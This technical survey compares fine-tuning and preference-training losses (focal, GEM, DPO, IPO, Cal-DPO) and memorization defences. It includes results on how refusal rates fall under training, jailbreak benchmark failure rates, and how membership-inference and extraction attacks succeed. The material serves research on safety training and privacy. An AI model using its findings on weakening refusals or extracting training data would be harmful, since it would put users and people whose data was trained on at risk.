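| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | As above | u − 0.1 | 0.89 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Focal | −(1 − p)^γ ln p | About (1 + γ)u^(γ+1) | 1.09 | 0.0004 | 0.00000004 |
| GEM | Same gradient as −β ln p^(β) | About u^(1/β) | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| Tempered focal | −gβ ln p^(β) | About (1 + γ)u^(γ+1/β) | 1.10 | 0.0002 | 0.00000001 |
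| −p | 1 − p | About u | 0.0099 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |

Only label smoothing has a gradient that changes sign. Under the other methods, training on a single fixed answer would eventually drive p to 1.

Focal loss can take a very long time to push a token's probability close to 1. With plain gradient descent on one token's score, raising the probability from 0.9 to 0.99 takes nearly 70,000 times as many steps under this focal loss as under the ordinary loss. In any realistic run the probability would stall, so focal loss behaves like a per-token loss threshold with a gradual cutoff. The stalling point is hard to choose in advance because it depends on the learning rate and the length of training. Adam, the usual optimizer, also rescales updates and could undo part of the slowdown if nearly every token in the data were already well learned.

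GEM has a finite target when the data contain several answers to the same prompt. In the earlier example, people give three good answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Ordinary training settles at those proportions. GEM with β = 0.8 makes the sharpened copy match them, which leaves the model itself at about 55%, 32% and 13%. With only one answer per prompt, there is nothing to flatten, so GEM and the ordinary loss have the same endpoint. Klypa and Cherednichenko note that GEM still gives a different model in practice because fine-tuning ends before reaching that endpoint. Part of GEM's effect therefore amounts to early stopping.

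The −p objective differs from a loss with a target probability. Its gradient is almost identical to that of the ordinary loss at p = 0.99 and 100 times weaker at p = 0.01. It therefore reduces the pressure to fit tokens the model finds unlikely but does nothing to stop the model from becoming certain. The same seems to be true of the bounded log-likelihood loss in *Don't Force the Fit*, which limits the gradient from low-probability tokens and otherwise preserves conventional training.

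### Variety against accuracy

Klypa and Cherednichenko trained their six general models for one epoch on Alpaca with each of these losses. For the Mistral model answering short prompts, word overlap was 44.5 after ordinary training, 29.3 with focal loss, 27.7 with GEM and 21.2 with tempered focal loss. Judged quality fell only from 4.2 to 4.0 out of 5. The answers were at most 64 tokens, but the pattern held for the three models they retested at 256 and 512 tokens.

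The mathematics results show more clearly how greater variety can lower accuracy. Each model generated 16 solutions per problem. Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct solution, and the average success rate is the share of all solutions that are correct. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, tempered focal loss raised coverage for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 81.7% to 88.0% compared with ordinary training, but the average success rate fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. The model trained with tempered focal loss was sampled at a temperature of 0.3 and the ordinary one at 1.0, because the former's results at 1.0 were too unstable. Coverage improved in all nine combinations of model and test. In the other eight, the average success rate fell by less or, in one case, rose slightly.

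### How much the model already knows

Li and colleagues compared the −p objective with ordinary training in areas where models have different amounts of prior knowledge. They estimated this knowledge roughly by the average probability a model assigns to the training tokens before fine-tuning. The average was about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 for medical reasoning and 0.01 for puzzles in which the model must read words drawn with text characters.

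| Task | Model | Ordinary loss | −p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.0% | 32.8% |
| Mathematics | DeepSeekMath-7B | 11.1% | 19.1% |
| Medicine | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 35.0% |
| Text-pattern puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2% | 0.0% |

The best objective therefore depends on what the model already knows. When the model is familiar with a subject, the training tokens to which it assigns low probability are often quirks of one person's solution, and ignoring them helps, but when the subject is new, those tokens contain what the model needs to learn. The best objective also differed between models in general instruction tuning, where the ordinary loss won head-to-head comparisons for a 3-billion-parameter model and −p won for a 14-billion-parameter one.

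The medical results are less settled than the table suggests. Xie and colleagues used a loss with the same gradient as −p on the same medical dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 38.6% with it, against 47.4% with ordinary training. That gap is 8.8 points, compared with 1.3 in the other paper, so details of the training setup seem to matter a lot.

The improvement in the mathematics results came from no longer trying to fit unlikely tokens, not from aiming below maximum likelihood. Li and colleagues found that simply excluding every token with a probability below 0.2 worked about as well as the loss −p. Training with −p also gave the training tokens a higher average probability than ordinary training did. Another loss they tried, ln(1 − p), has a push equal to p, so it pushes hardest on tokens that are already almost certain, and it too beat the ordinary loss on mathematics.

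*Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* (2026) attributes most forgetting of prior knowledge during fine-tuning to unlikely tokens. *Navigating the Pareto Frontier of Alignment* (2026) also argues that the ordinary loss raises the probability of such tokens too strongly and causes overconfidence, but it cautions that −p-style training barely raises their probability and so makes new concepts harder to learn.

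That warning applies directly to safety data. In the earlier example of two poison-recipe requests, the model might start its refusal with a probability of 0.95 for the blunt request but only 0.01 for the one disguised as homework. For the disguised request, −p would push on the refusal's first token 100 times more weakly than ordinary training does, and a rule that excludes tokens below 0.2 would skip it. One safety dataset can thus contain examples from both the familiar and unfamiliar ends of Li and colleagues' scale, and the developer deliberately included the unfamiliar ones. Focal loss does roughly the opposite of −p, since it keeps pushing on the disguised case and nearly stops on the blunt one.

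### Confidence that rises without better answers

One argument for finite targets is that ordinary fine-tuning makes models overconfident. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested this with six models on translation, reading comprehension and school mathematics. It tracked the average log-probability each model gave to its own answers over ten epochs.

In one example, a model correctly answered that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it denied this with a score of 0.70. Across the 18 pairings of model and task, confidence rose from one epoch to the next on between 51% and 68% of test items. In 13 of the 18 pairings, most of those increases came without a better answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on reading comprehension, confidence rose without a better answer in 44.9% of cases and with one in 8.3%.

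The 13 pairings include all those for reading comprehension and mathematics. In translation, confidence and quality usually rose together. "Without a better answer" also covers answers that stayed the same, so the evidence that confidence rose more than quality is stronger than the evidence that quality fell.

Fine-tuning worsened calibration about as often as it improved it. The paper measured how well 12 confidence scores ranked good answers above bad ones, across 216 combinations of score, model and task. The ranking got worse in 112 and better in 104. A finite target would limit how high confidence rises, but this ranking depends on whether confidence is higher for good answers than for bad ones. Holding every token's probability near 0.9 could even make good and bad answers harder to tell apart.

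### Should a refusal keep several answers open?

Klypa and Cherednichenko tested safety with 100 harmful requests from each of two benchmarks, Malicious Instruct and HarmBench, sampling ten answers per request. Four of their six models complied with nearly everything after any kind of training. The other two, Qwen-3-8B and Phi-4-14B, had some safety training that fine-tuning could weaken. The table gives the percentage of answers that were not refusals.

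| Loss | Malicious Instruct, Qwen | Malicious Instruct, Phi | HarmBench, Qwen | HarmBench, Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.4 | 49.3 | 82.2 | 79.4 |
| Focal | 54.3 | 52.8 | 79.2 | 81.2 |
| GEM | 61.9 | 56.7 | 83.4 | 82.2 |
| Tempered focal | 56.8 | 52.4 | 79.5 | 81.7 |

They conclude that tempered focal loss does not make the safety-trained models more vulnerable, but failures on Malicious Instruct rose by 2.4 and 3.1 points. That test has only 100 requests, so differences this small could be chance, and the changes on HarmBench have no consistent direction. GEM's increase of about 7.5 points on both models is less likely to be chance. Because Alpaca consists of ordinary instructions, these tests measure how well existing refusals survive unrelated training, not what happens when a developer uses one of these losses to teach refusals.

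Targets that give a training example's token about the same probability can describe very different models, depending on how they distribute the rest. Suppose the target for the first token of a refusal is 0.9, and the original model complied with the request 99% of the time. Under a KL penalty, the remaining 10% follows the reference model, so about 9.9% of answers would still begin by complying. Someone who asked ten times would have roughly a 65% chance of getting at least one such answer. Under label smoothing, the 10% would go to arbitrary tokens. If the 10% followed a teacher that always refuses but varies its wording, almost none of it would lead to compliance.

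The mathematics results point to the same difficulty. A loss that raises coverage but lowers average success can be worthwhile in mathematics, because one correct solution among 16 is enough to solve a problem. That tradeoff is riskier for refusals, since an attacker may need only one failure among 16.

A developer could instead set γ separately for each token, keeping it at 1 where the model decides whether to refuse and lowering it where the choice affects only the wording. This requires knowing which tokens determine the decision, as do methods that constrain safety tokens directly. A loss on a single demonstration can't identify them, because it treats a differently worded refusal and the first word of a poison recipe alike, as tokens other than the demonstrated one. Preference training provides this information by pairing the wanted answer with one to avoid, and its target is a margin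 between the two.

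## How does preference training behave with a finite target?

Developers often train models on comparisons instead of single demonstrations. Each example has a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. In safety training, the better answer might be a refusal and the other a poison recipe. In the older method, developers train a separate reward model to predict the labels, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score higher. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the labels.

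DPO starts from the older method's objective, which is the reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The best model under that objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Solving for r gives β times the log of the model's probability over the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels between two answers to the same prompt, so the difference in reward is βΔ, where

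Δ = ln[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − ln[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)].

Here π is the model's probability, π_ref is the reference model's, y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and Δ is the margin. At a margin of 5 nats, training has multiplied the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by e^5, or about 148.

DPO assumes that a rater picks the preferred answer with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the margin and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Its loss is −ln σ(βΔ), so training still maximizes likelihood, but of the labels instead of the text. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0 nats, 0.47 at 5, 0.11 at 22 and 0.007 at 50. It keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

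### Why unanimous labels remove the limit

When raters disagree, DPO has a finite target. If 90% prefer the first answer, the loss is lowest where σ(βΔ) = 0.9, so at β = 0.1 the margin Δ is 22 nats. At 99% agreement the margin is 46 nats, and at 100% it is infinite. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the last result holds at any β, so the KL penalty loses its effect where the labels agree most.

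Real agreement may be much lower than it appears in preference data. If 80% of people would prefer the first answer but the dataset has only one label for the pair, that pair looks unanimous. Supervised fine-tuning has the same problem when it fits a single respondent. A separate reward model gives some accidental protection, because in practice it underfits such labels and its scores stay finite.

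Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three possible answers, a, b and c, and one label for each pair: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. DPO drove the probability of a to 1 at every strength of regularization they tried. In a related test, one answer never won a comparison, and DPO drove its probability to zero. When the set of possible answers is large and the dataset is small, many answers will have no recorded win simply because they rarely appear.

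### Two finite targets

Identity preference optimization (IPO), introduced by Azar and colleagues, replaces DPO's loss with (Δ − 1/(2τ))², where Δ is the margin and τ plays the role of β. The loss is lowest when the margin is 1/(2τ), which is 5 nats at τ = 0.1. If the margin goes higher, the gradient brings it back down.

Disagreement among raters changes this target only slightly. If a share p of them prefer the first answer, the best margin is (2p − 1)/(2τ). With τ = 0.1, that is 4 nats at 90% agreement, 4.9 at 99% and 5 at 100%. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the reward behind IPO as the probability that an answer beats one drawn from the reference model. This reward can't exceed 1, whereas DPO's has no upper bound. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which includes an IPO-based version of its safety training, also attributes DPO's over-optimization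 to an unbounded reward that can overwhelm the KL term.

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, applies label smoothing to the preference labels. It treats each label as wrong with probability ε, so the loss becomes

L = −(1 − ε) ln σ(βΔ) − ε ln σ(−βΔ).

The loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = 1 − ε, where Δ is the margin and ε is the assumed error rate of the labels. With ε and β both at 0.1, the margin is 22 nats, the same as for ordinary DPO with 90% agreement. This multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by about 3.5 billion. An ε of 0.1 therefore leaves the rejected answer with far less than a 10% chance, because dividing by β turns the assumed error rate into a much more extreme preference in the model.

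A fourth loss, the hinge loss from the SLiC method, is max(0, 1 − βΔ). It raises the margin until it reaches 1/β but doesn't lower margins above that, so it is the preference version of a one-sided loss threshold. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes βΔ upward, with β, τ and ε all at 0.1. The IPO column uses the loss above multiplied by τ², or (τΔ − 1/2)², which keeps the same target but gives numbers on a similar scale to the others. Negative numbers mean that training reduces the margin.

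| Margin | DPO | Conservative DPO | IPO | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 5 nats | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0 | 1 |
| 22 nats | 0.10 | 0 | −3.4 | 0 |
| 50 nats | 0.007 | −0.09 | −9.0 | 0 |

When a pair's margin passes its target, IPO's correction grows with the overshoot, while conservative DPO's never exceeds ε. Conservative DPO will therefore be slow to bring back a margin that training on other pairs has pushed far past its target.

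### The same margin can mean different refusal rates

The margin measures change from the reference model, so the result depends on which answers the reference model already prefers. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that an IPO-trained model ranks every pair correctly only if the target margin, 1/(2τ), is large enough to overcome the reference model's bias toward the wrong answer.

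In the earlier example, the model starts a refusal with probability 0.95 for the blunt poison request and 0.01 for the one disguised as homework. Suppose the only alternative is to comply. A margin of 5 nats multiplies the odds of refusing by 148 in both cases, which raises the refusal rate to 99.96% for the blunt request but only to 60% for the disguised one. Raising the refusal rate for the disguised request to 99% would require a margin of 9.2 nats, or a τ of about 0.054.

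Answer length also complicates the choice of target. DPO and IPO normally sum the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so a 5-nat margin can come from the decision to refuse or from many small changes in wording.

### When both answers become less likely

A target margin also does not determine the probability of each answer. Suppose a model can open its response with either of two refusals, each with probability 40%, or with a compliant answer, at 20%. The first refusal is labeled as better than the second, and the target margin is 5 nats. The model meets that target if the probabilities of the first refusal, the second refusal and the compliant answer are about 79.5%, 0.5% and 20%, but also if they are about 4%, 0.03% and 96%. The IPO loss is zero in both cases, but the model refuses 80% of the time in the first case and 4% in the second.

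Azar and colleagues acknowledge this gap in an appendix. They prove that IPO has a unique solution when the data cover every answer the reference model can give, but no dataset of written answers comes close to full coverage. They also show that infinitely many models minimize the loss when there are three possible answers and only two are labeled.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the preferred answer's likelihood during preference training. To isolate it, they trained models with DPO on a single prompt that asks whether the model agrees with a statement, with one-token answers. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

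| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred token | Tokens with another meaning that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None of note |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. The dangerous cases were those where the two answers had similar meanings. Razin and colleagues found similar results with IPO instead of DPO.

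They explain this by how a language model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the model's internal state. Training on a pair moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two vectors are similar, their shared meaning cancels, and the difference can point in almost any direction.

In a made-up example, No is (−2, 1), Never is (−3, 0) and Yes is (2, 1), where the first number represents agreement. No minus Never is (1, 1), and moving the state by that amount changes the score of No by −1, Never by −3 and Yes by +3. This raises No relative to Never, but it also moves the model toward Yes because Never is the stronger denial.

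A finite target limits this movement, but not necessarily enough. Each such step adds 2 nats to the margin between No and Never, so IPO with a 5-nat target would stop after 2.5 steps. By then, Yes would have gained 10 nats on No, multiplying the odds of Yes over No by about 22,000.

Razin and colleagues then used DPO solely to teach refusal. They took two models that already had some safety training, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each write two answers to unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. They ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a reward model to choose between two answers of the same kind. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts.

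The best remedy they found was to filter the data, training on only the 5% of pairs for which the model's internal representations of the two answers were least similar. This raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but beyond that refusal rates fell again.

### Anchoring the likelihood as well as the margin

Another remedy adds a loss that keeps the preferred answer's likelihood from falling. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adds two squared terms to a DPO-style loss. One pulls the preferred answer's log-ratio, ln(π/π_ref), toward +1/(2β), and the other pulls the rejected answer's toward −1/(2β). At β = 0.1, meeting these targets makes the preferred answer about 148 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected answer about 1/148 as likely.

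The Cal-DPO paper compared Cal-DPO with DPO on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model. Under DPO, the preferred answers became less likely than they had been in the reference model. Under Cal-DPO, their likelihood rose and stayed above the reference level, and the model did better on reasoning benchmarks.

The anchor doesn't always provide a finite target, because a probability can't exceed 1. An answer that starts above 1/148, or about 0.7%, can't become 148 times as likely. Cal-DPO would keep pushing the refusal that starts at 40% toward certainty, as ordinary fine-tuning does. The target is reachable only if the answer's total loss under the reference model exceeds 5 nats, which usually means a long answer.

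For long answers, the target likelihood does little to constrain how often the model refuses. A particular refusal might start with probability e^−50 and reach its target of e^−45, while almost all the probability remains on other answers, some of them compliant. If training meets the target, Cal-DPO prevents the refusals in the dataset from becoming less likely, but the model could still refuse less often overall.

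A simpler anchor is to add the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answer. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) lists Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron among the models trained this way. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the added loss prevented the drop in refusals but raised refusal rates less than filtering the data did. Adding this loss also reintroduces an objective with no finite target.

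### Does more likelihood or a larger margin help?

Shi and colleagues tested whether it is worth keeping the preferred answer's likelihood high. They trained models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings for each, and tracked likelihoods on held-out pairs. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with answers from other models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

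The best results usually came at a moderate likelihood for the preferred answer, not at the highest likelihood or the widest gap between the preferred and rejected answers. A curve with one bend fitted the relationship between likelihood and win probability with about 25% less error than a straight line, a large reduction even allowing for the curve's extra parameter. Very large gaps were associated with worse answers, especially under DPO and IPO after 1,000 training steps, so IPO's finite target did not prevent over-optimization here.

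Models with higher likelihoods did better on factual questions, while those with somewhat lower likelihoods gave more varied answers and did better on open-ended prompts. Deciding whether to refuse seems closer to answering a factual question because only one choice is right. A likelihood that suits general chat may therefore be too low for refusals. Shi and colleagues did not measure refusal rates separately.

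They suggest stopping training when the entropy across the model's ten most likely tokens starts to fall. Entropy first rises because the preferred answer's tokens lose probability and the alternatives catch up, which makes the distribution more even. It falls once the alternatives overtake those tokens and the distribution becomes uneven again. Under DPO and IPO, this turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability. Under the hinge loss, the warning sign was that the ten most likely tokens together lost probability to the rest of the vocabulary.

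*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measures KL divergence from the reference model instead of likelihood. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell. In runs with weak regularization, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of the data.

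They fitted the results with a formula from earlier work on separate reward models, d(a − b ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants. The formula peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), so there is a best distance from the reference model. Finding it requires measuring quality, because neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking the pairs indicated where it was.

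IPO did better than DPO and SLiC, which performed much alike. It stayed closer to the reference model at the same β and was less prone to over-optimization, with little or none at 6.9 billion parameters. As the paper writes the losses, IPO and SLiC both have a target margin of 1/β, but SLiC only raises margins that are below the target, while IPO also lowers those above it. This is the closest result to the missing comparison between flooding and a one-sided threshold, and it favors lowering margins that overshoot. However, the losses also differ below the target, where IPO's gradient shrinks as a pair approaches it and SLiC's stays at full strength until the pair gets there.

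Win rates at first improved as the preferred summaries became less likely and declined only later, so falling likelihood was not harmful in itself. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues argue that some drop in likelihood is expected, because the reference model has usually just had supervised training on the preferred answers, and any move away from it tends to make them less likely. In a small artificial problem with a single preference pair, however, training with any of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

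These studies mostly measure general quality on models that are now old. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert recalls that work on DPO methods in 2024 felt as exciting as reinforcement learning did in 2025.

### Stopping at a distance from the reference model

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) presents a way to make preference training weaken on its own. The method multiplies each pair's loss by a capped weight, the product of π/π_ref for the preferred answer and π/π_ref for the rejected one. This weight estimates how much the pair would matter if the answers came from the current model instead of the reference model.

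Suppose training has lowered the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 nats and that of the rejected answer by 7. The margin is then 5 nats, and ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 still updates on the pair at 76% of the initial strength. The new weight is e^−9, or about 0.0001, so the pair barely affects the model. Likelihood displacement therefore nearly stops the updates that cause it, but nothing restores the lost likelihood.

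Nguyen and colleagues tested their weighted method on Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With weak regularization (β = 0.01), most of the other methods reached their best win rate after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse. The weighted method kept its performance and settled at a KL divergence of roughly 30 nats (a square root of about 5.5). Nguyen and colleagues compare this to early stopping without an evaluation set. However, they did not choose that divergence as a target. With stronger regularization (β = 0.1), their method moved further from the reference model than the others did.

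On a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, GPT-4 preferred the weighted model's answers over the dataset's own 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO and 66.5% for DPO with an added supervised loss. Each model trained for one full epoch, so an earlier DPO checkpoint might achieve part of the gain.

### A separate target for each pair

IPO sets the same target margin for every pair of answers, whether the preference is subtle or obvious. Reward-model distillation instead trains the language model to match a reward model's estimate of the gap between the two answers, so each pair has its own finite target. These targets are only as good as the reward model. According to *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024), distillation performs about as well as earlier direct methods on unbiased preference data and significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data.

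*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) uses a reward model to reweight DPO's loss, strengthening the signal from pairs with a small estimated reward gap and weakening it for pairs with a large one. For an estimated gap of 0.5, DPO's ideal margin at β = 0.1 is 5 nats, and a coefficient of 1.8 would raise it to 9. An earlier method, β-DPO, adjusts β for each batch according to the batch's average margin. Rho objects that one value can't suit a batch of mixed pairs. Flooding a batch's average loss has the same problem.

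Rho's method has a finite ideal margin only when averaged over raters who sometimes disagree. If a pair appears once, with one label, multiplying its DPO loss by a positive weight changes the speed of training but not the endpoint, and the loss still falls as the margin grows without limit. For such pairs, the method works much like focal loss.

In tests on Reddit summaries with a 7-billion-parameter model, Rho's method beat β-DPO, the strongest alternative, by about 5% in net win rate at standard sampling temperatures and by 11.3% at a high temperature. Most of the improvement came from strengthening training on the hard pairs. Weakening it on the easy pairs mattered mainly when the model always chose its most likely token. The result therefore supports training harder on subtle preferences more than it supports lowering the target for obvious ones.

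## Does stopping short reduce memorization?

Memorization is the harm most directly tied to likelihood. It becomes a safety problem when fine-tuning data contains private messages, copyrighted text or samples of dangerous material. Researchers measure memorization in two main ways, and holding the loss at a target affects the two measures very differently.

A training passage is extractably memorized if the model reproduces it word for word when given its beginning. The usual test uses greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, give a model 50 tokens and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. The result depends only on whether each correct token ranks first in the model's predictions.

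In membership inference, an attacker who already has an example tries to work out whether it was in the model's training data. The answer could reveal, say, that someone was a patient at a certain hospital. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) describe the common method, which is to compute a score, typically from the model's loss on the example, and guess "member" if the score passes a threshold. Membership inference therefore depends mostly on the likelihood the model assigns to the example.

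### How a model can stop short and still recite

A token with a probability above 0.5 is always the most likely one, so greedy decoding picks it. If every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding reproduces the whole passage, even though the loss is 0.67 nats per token. Sampling from the same probabilities would produce the passage about once in 400 trillion attempts.

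A flood level of 0.1 nats is far below that. If the loss is spread evenly, every token has a probability of 0.905 and flooding does not reduce greedy recall. Flooding helps against plain sampling, which would reproduce the 50 tokens only 0.7% of the time. But many applications sample at a lower temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, which raises the chance of a full copy to at least 58%.

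If the loss is uneven, as many as seven tokens could have probabilities below 0.5 within the passage's total loss of 5 nats. If another token is more likely than the correct one at any of those positions, greedy decoding departs from the passage there. Greedy recall of this passage is guaranteed only when the average loss is below 0.014 nats, because then no token's probability can be below 0.5. There is no useful loss threshold above which recall is sure to fail, because a token with a probability of 0.1 is still the first choice if the other 0.9 is spread thinly over thousands of alternatives.

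Label smoothing spreads the remainder in this way, so it does not reduce greedy recall even with a low target. A KL penalty can stop greedy decoding from reproducing the memorized text, because it gives most of the remainder to the tokens that had high probability under the reference model. If the reference model gave the correct token a probability of r and a rival token q, the rival becomes more likely than the correct token when λ(q − r) is greater than 1, where λ is the weight of the penalty. With r = 0.1, q = 0.8 and λ = 2, the correct token settles at 0.40 and the rival at 0.53. This result follows from the formula for the target, but a penalty this strong would also stop the model from learning many things the developer wants it to learn.

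A classifier's counterpart to greedy recall is predicting its training labels correctly. Ishida and colleagues found that as the flood level rose, their networks eventually no longer fit all the labels. But at the flood level with the best validation accuracy, the network often still made no training errors. Developers would normally choose that level, so flooding can leave every label memorized.

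### What a loss floor hides

*RelaxLoss* (Chen, Yu and Fritz, 2022) defends against membership inference with a method closely related to flooding. While a batch's average loss is above a target α, training proceeds as usual. Below α, the method alternates between two kinds of update from one epoch to the next. The first is gradient ascent, as in flooding. The second holds the correct class's probability fixed and trains the model to spread the remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes. This spreading is meant to protect accuracy by stopping any single wrong class from overtaking the correct one, so that likelihoods fall but ranks are preserved.

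Training toward a target loss works well against simple attacks that try to identify training examples. On CIFAR-10, an attack that thresholds the loss had an AUC of 0.84 after ordinary training. AUC is the chance that the attack scores a random training example above a random new one, so 0.5 is guesswork. RelaxLoss lowered the AUC to 0.67 with a target loss α of 0.5, and to 0.57 with α at 1.0. The gap between average training and test loss shrank. The training losses also became more varied, because ascent steps tend to raise high losses more than low ones. At equal test accuracy, RelaxLoss reduced attack AUC by up to 26% relative to early stopping on CIFAR-10 and by up to 46% on CIFAR-100.

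Chen and colleagues then let the attacker know about the defense and calibrate on models trained the same way. The last column below shows the best of these adaptive attacks. The column before it, calculated from their accuracy figures, gives the success rate of a crude attack that ignores the loss and guesses "member" whenever the model gets the label right. If half the examples being guessed are members, that rate is 50% plus half the gap between training and test accuracy.

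| Data and network | Target loss α | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Label-only guess | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 1.0 | 87.0% | 73.8% | 56.6% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 0.4 | 99.5% | 74.4% | 62.6% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet20 | 3.0 | 52.7% | 35.1% | 58.8% | 57.8% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG11 | 0.5 | 99.7% | 41.4% | 79.2% | 84.2% |
| Tissue images | 0.2 | 90.1% | 78.4% | 55.9% | 56.6% |
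| Hospital records | 2.5 | 67.1% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 53.8% |
| Shopping records | 0.8 | 99.8% | 89.1% | 55.4% | 56.0% |

With RelaxLoss, the best attack does about as well as the label-only guess in five of the seven rows. Without it, the best attack on the first model succeeded 87.3% of the time, compared with about 65% for the label-only guess. So RelaxLoss removed most of the information an attacker could get from the loss, but not the information in how the model ranks the labels. The shopping records also illustrate the argument about greedy decoding. Their target loss was 0.8 nats, which is above 0.69, and the model still ranked the correct label first for 99.8% of its training examples.

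These results are averages over many examples, and Aerni and colleagues argue that averages are the wrong thing to measure. Using 20,000 image classifiers trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, they set an attack's threshold so that it misclassified at most one in a thousand non-members as members. The attack identified about 4% of members over the whole dataset, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed image. The most exposed images were mislabeled, ambiguous or odd, such as a boat on land.

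They went on to retest five defenses, RelaxLoss among them, with attacks adapted to each defense and aimed at examples designed to be as exposed as the worst real ones. Earlier evaluations had understated the leakage by an order of magnitude, and none of the five protected the most exposed examples effectively. A well-tuned version of DP-SGD, which caps each example's gradient and adds random noise, did better at similar accuracy. (They tuned it for accuracy, to the point where its formal privacy guarantee meant nothing.)

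A floor on the average loss would not protect odd examples. Suppose a mislabeled photograph has a loss of 6 nats under models that never trained on it, and 2 nats under a model trained on it with a floor of 1 nat. A loss of 2 nats is unremarkable next to the other training losses, but an attacker who has trained comparison models without the photograph would expect 6, and could take the lower loss as evidence that the photograph was in the training set.

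### Leaving tokens out

In 2024, researchers tried to stop language models from memorizing by changing the training loss, with mixed results. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) directly targets how the model ranks possible next tokens. Its goldfish loss leaves out about one in every k tokens, with k usually 3 or 4. The model still reads the omitted tokens as context but is never trained to predict them. To reproduce the passage later, it has to guess each omitted token, and a wrong guess makes its output diverge from the original.

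Training has to omit the same tokens each time a passage appears. If the choice were random, the model would eventually train on every token of a passage it saw many times. The recommended version therefore decides whether to omit a token by hashing the 13 tokens before it.

Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for 100 epochs on 100 Wikipedia articles, a setup meant to force memorization. After standard training the model could reproduce 84 of the articles, but after training with the goldfish loss at k = 4 it could reproduce none. The main drawback is that the method needs more text, because tokens omitted from the loss provide no training signal. At k = 4, getting the training signal of 20 billion tokens requires 26.7 billion. Performance on standard benchmarks barely changed.

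A loss threshold on each token also excludes tokens from the loss, but only after the model has learned them. A threshold of 0.1 nats excludes a token once its probability reaches 0.905, long after it has become the model's top prediction. The goldfish loss excludes its tokens from the start of training, and this timing probably matters more for verbatim recall than the number of tokens excluded.

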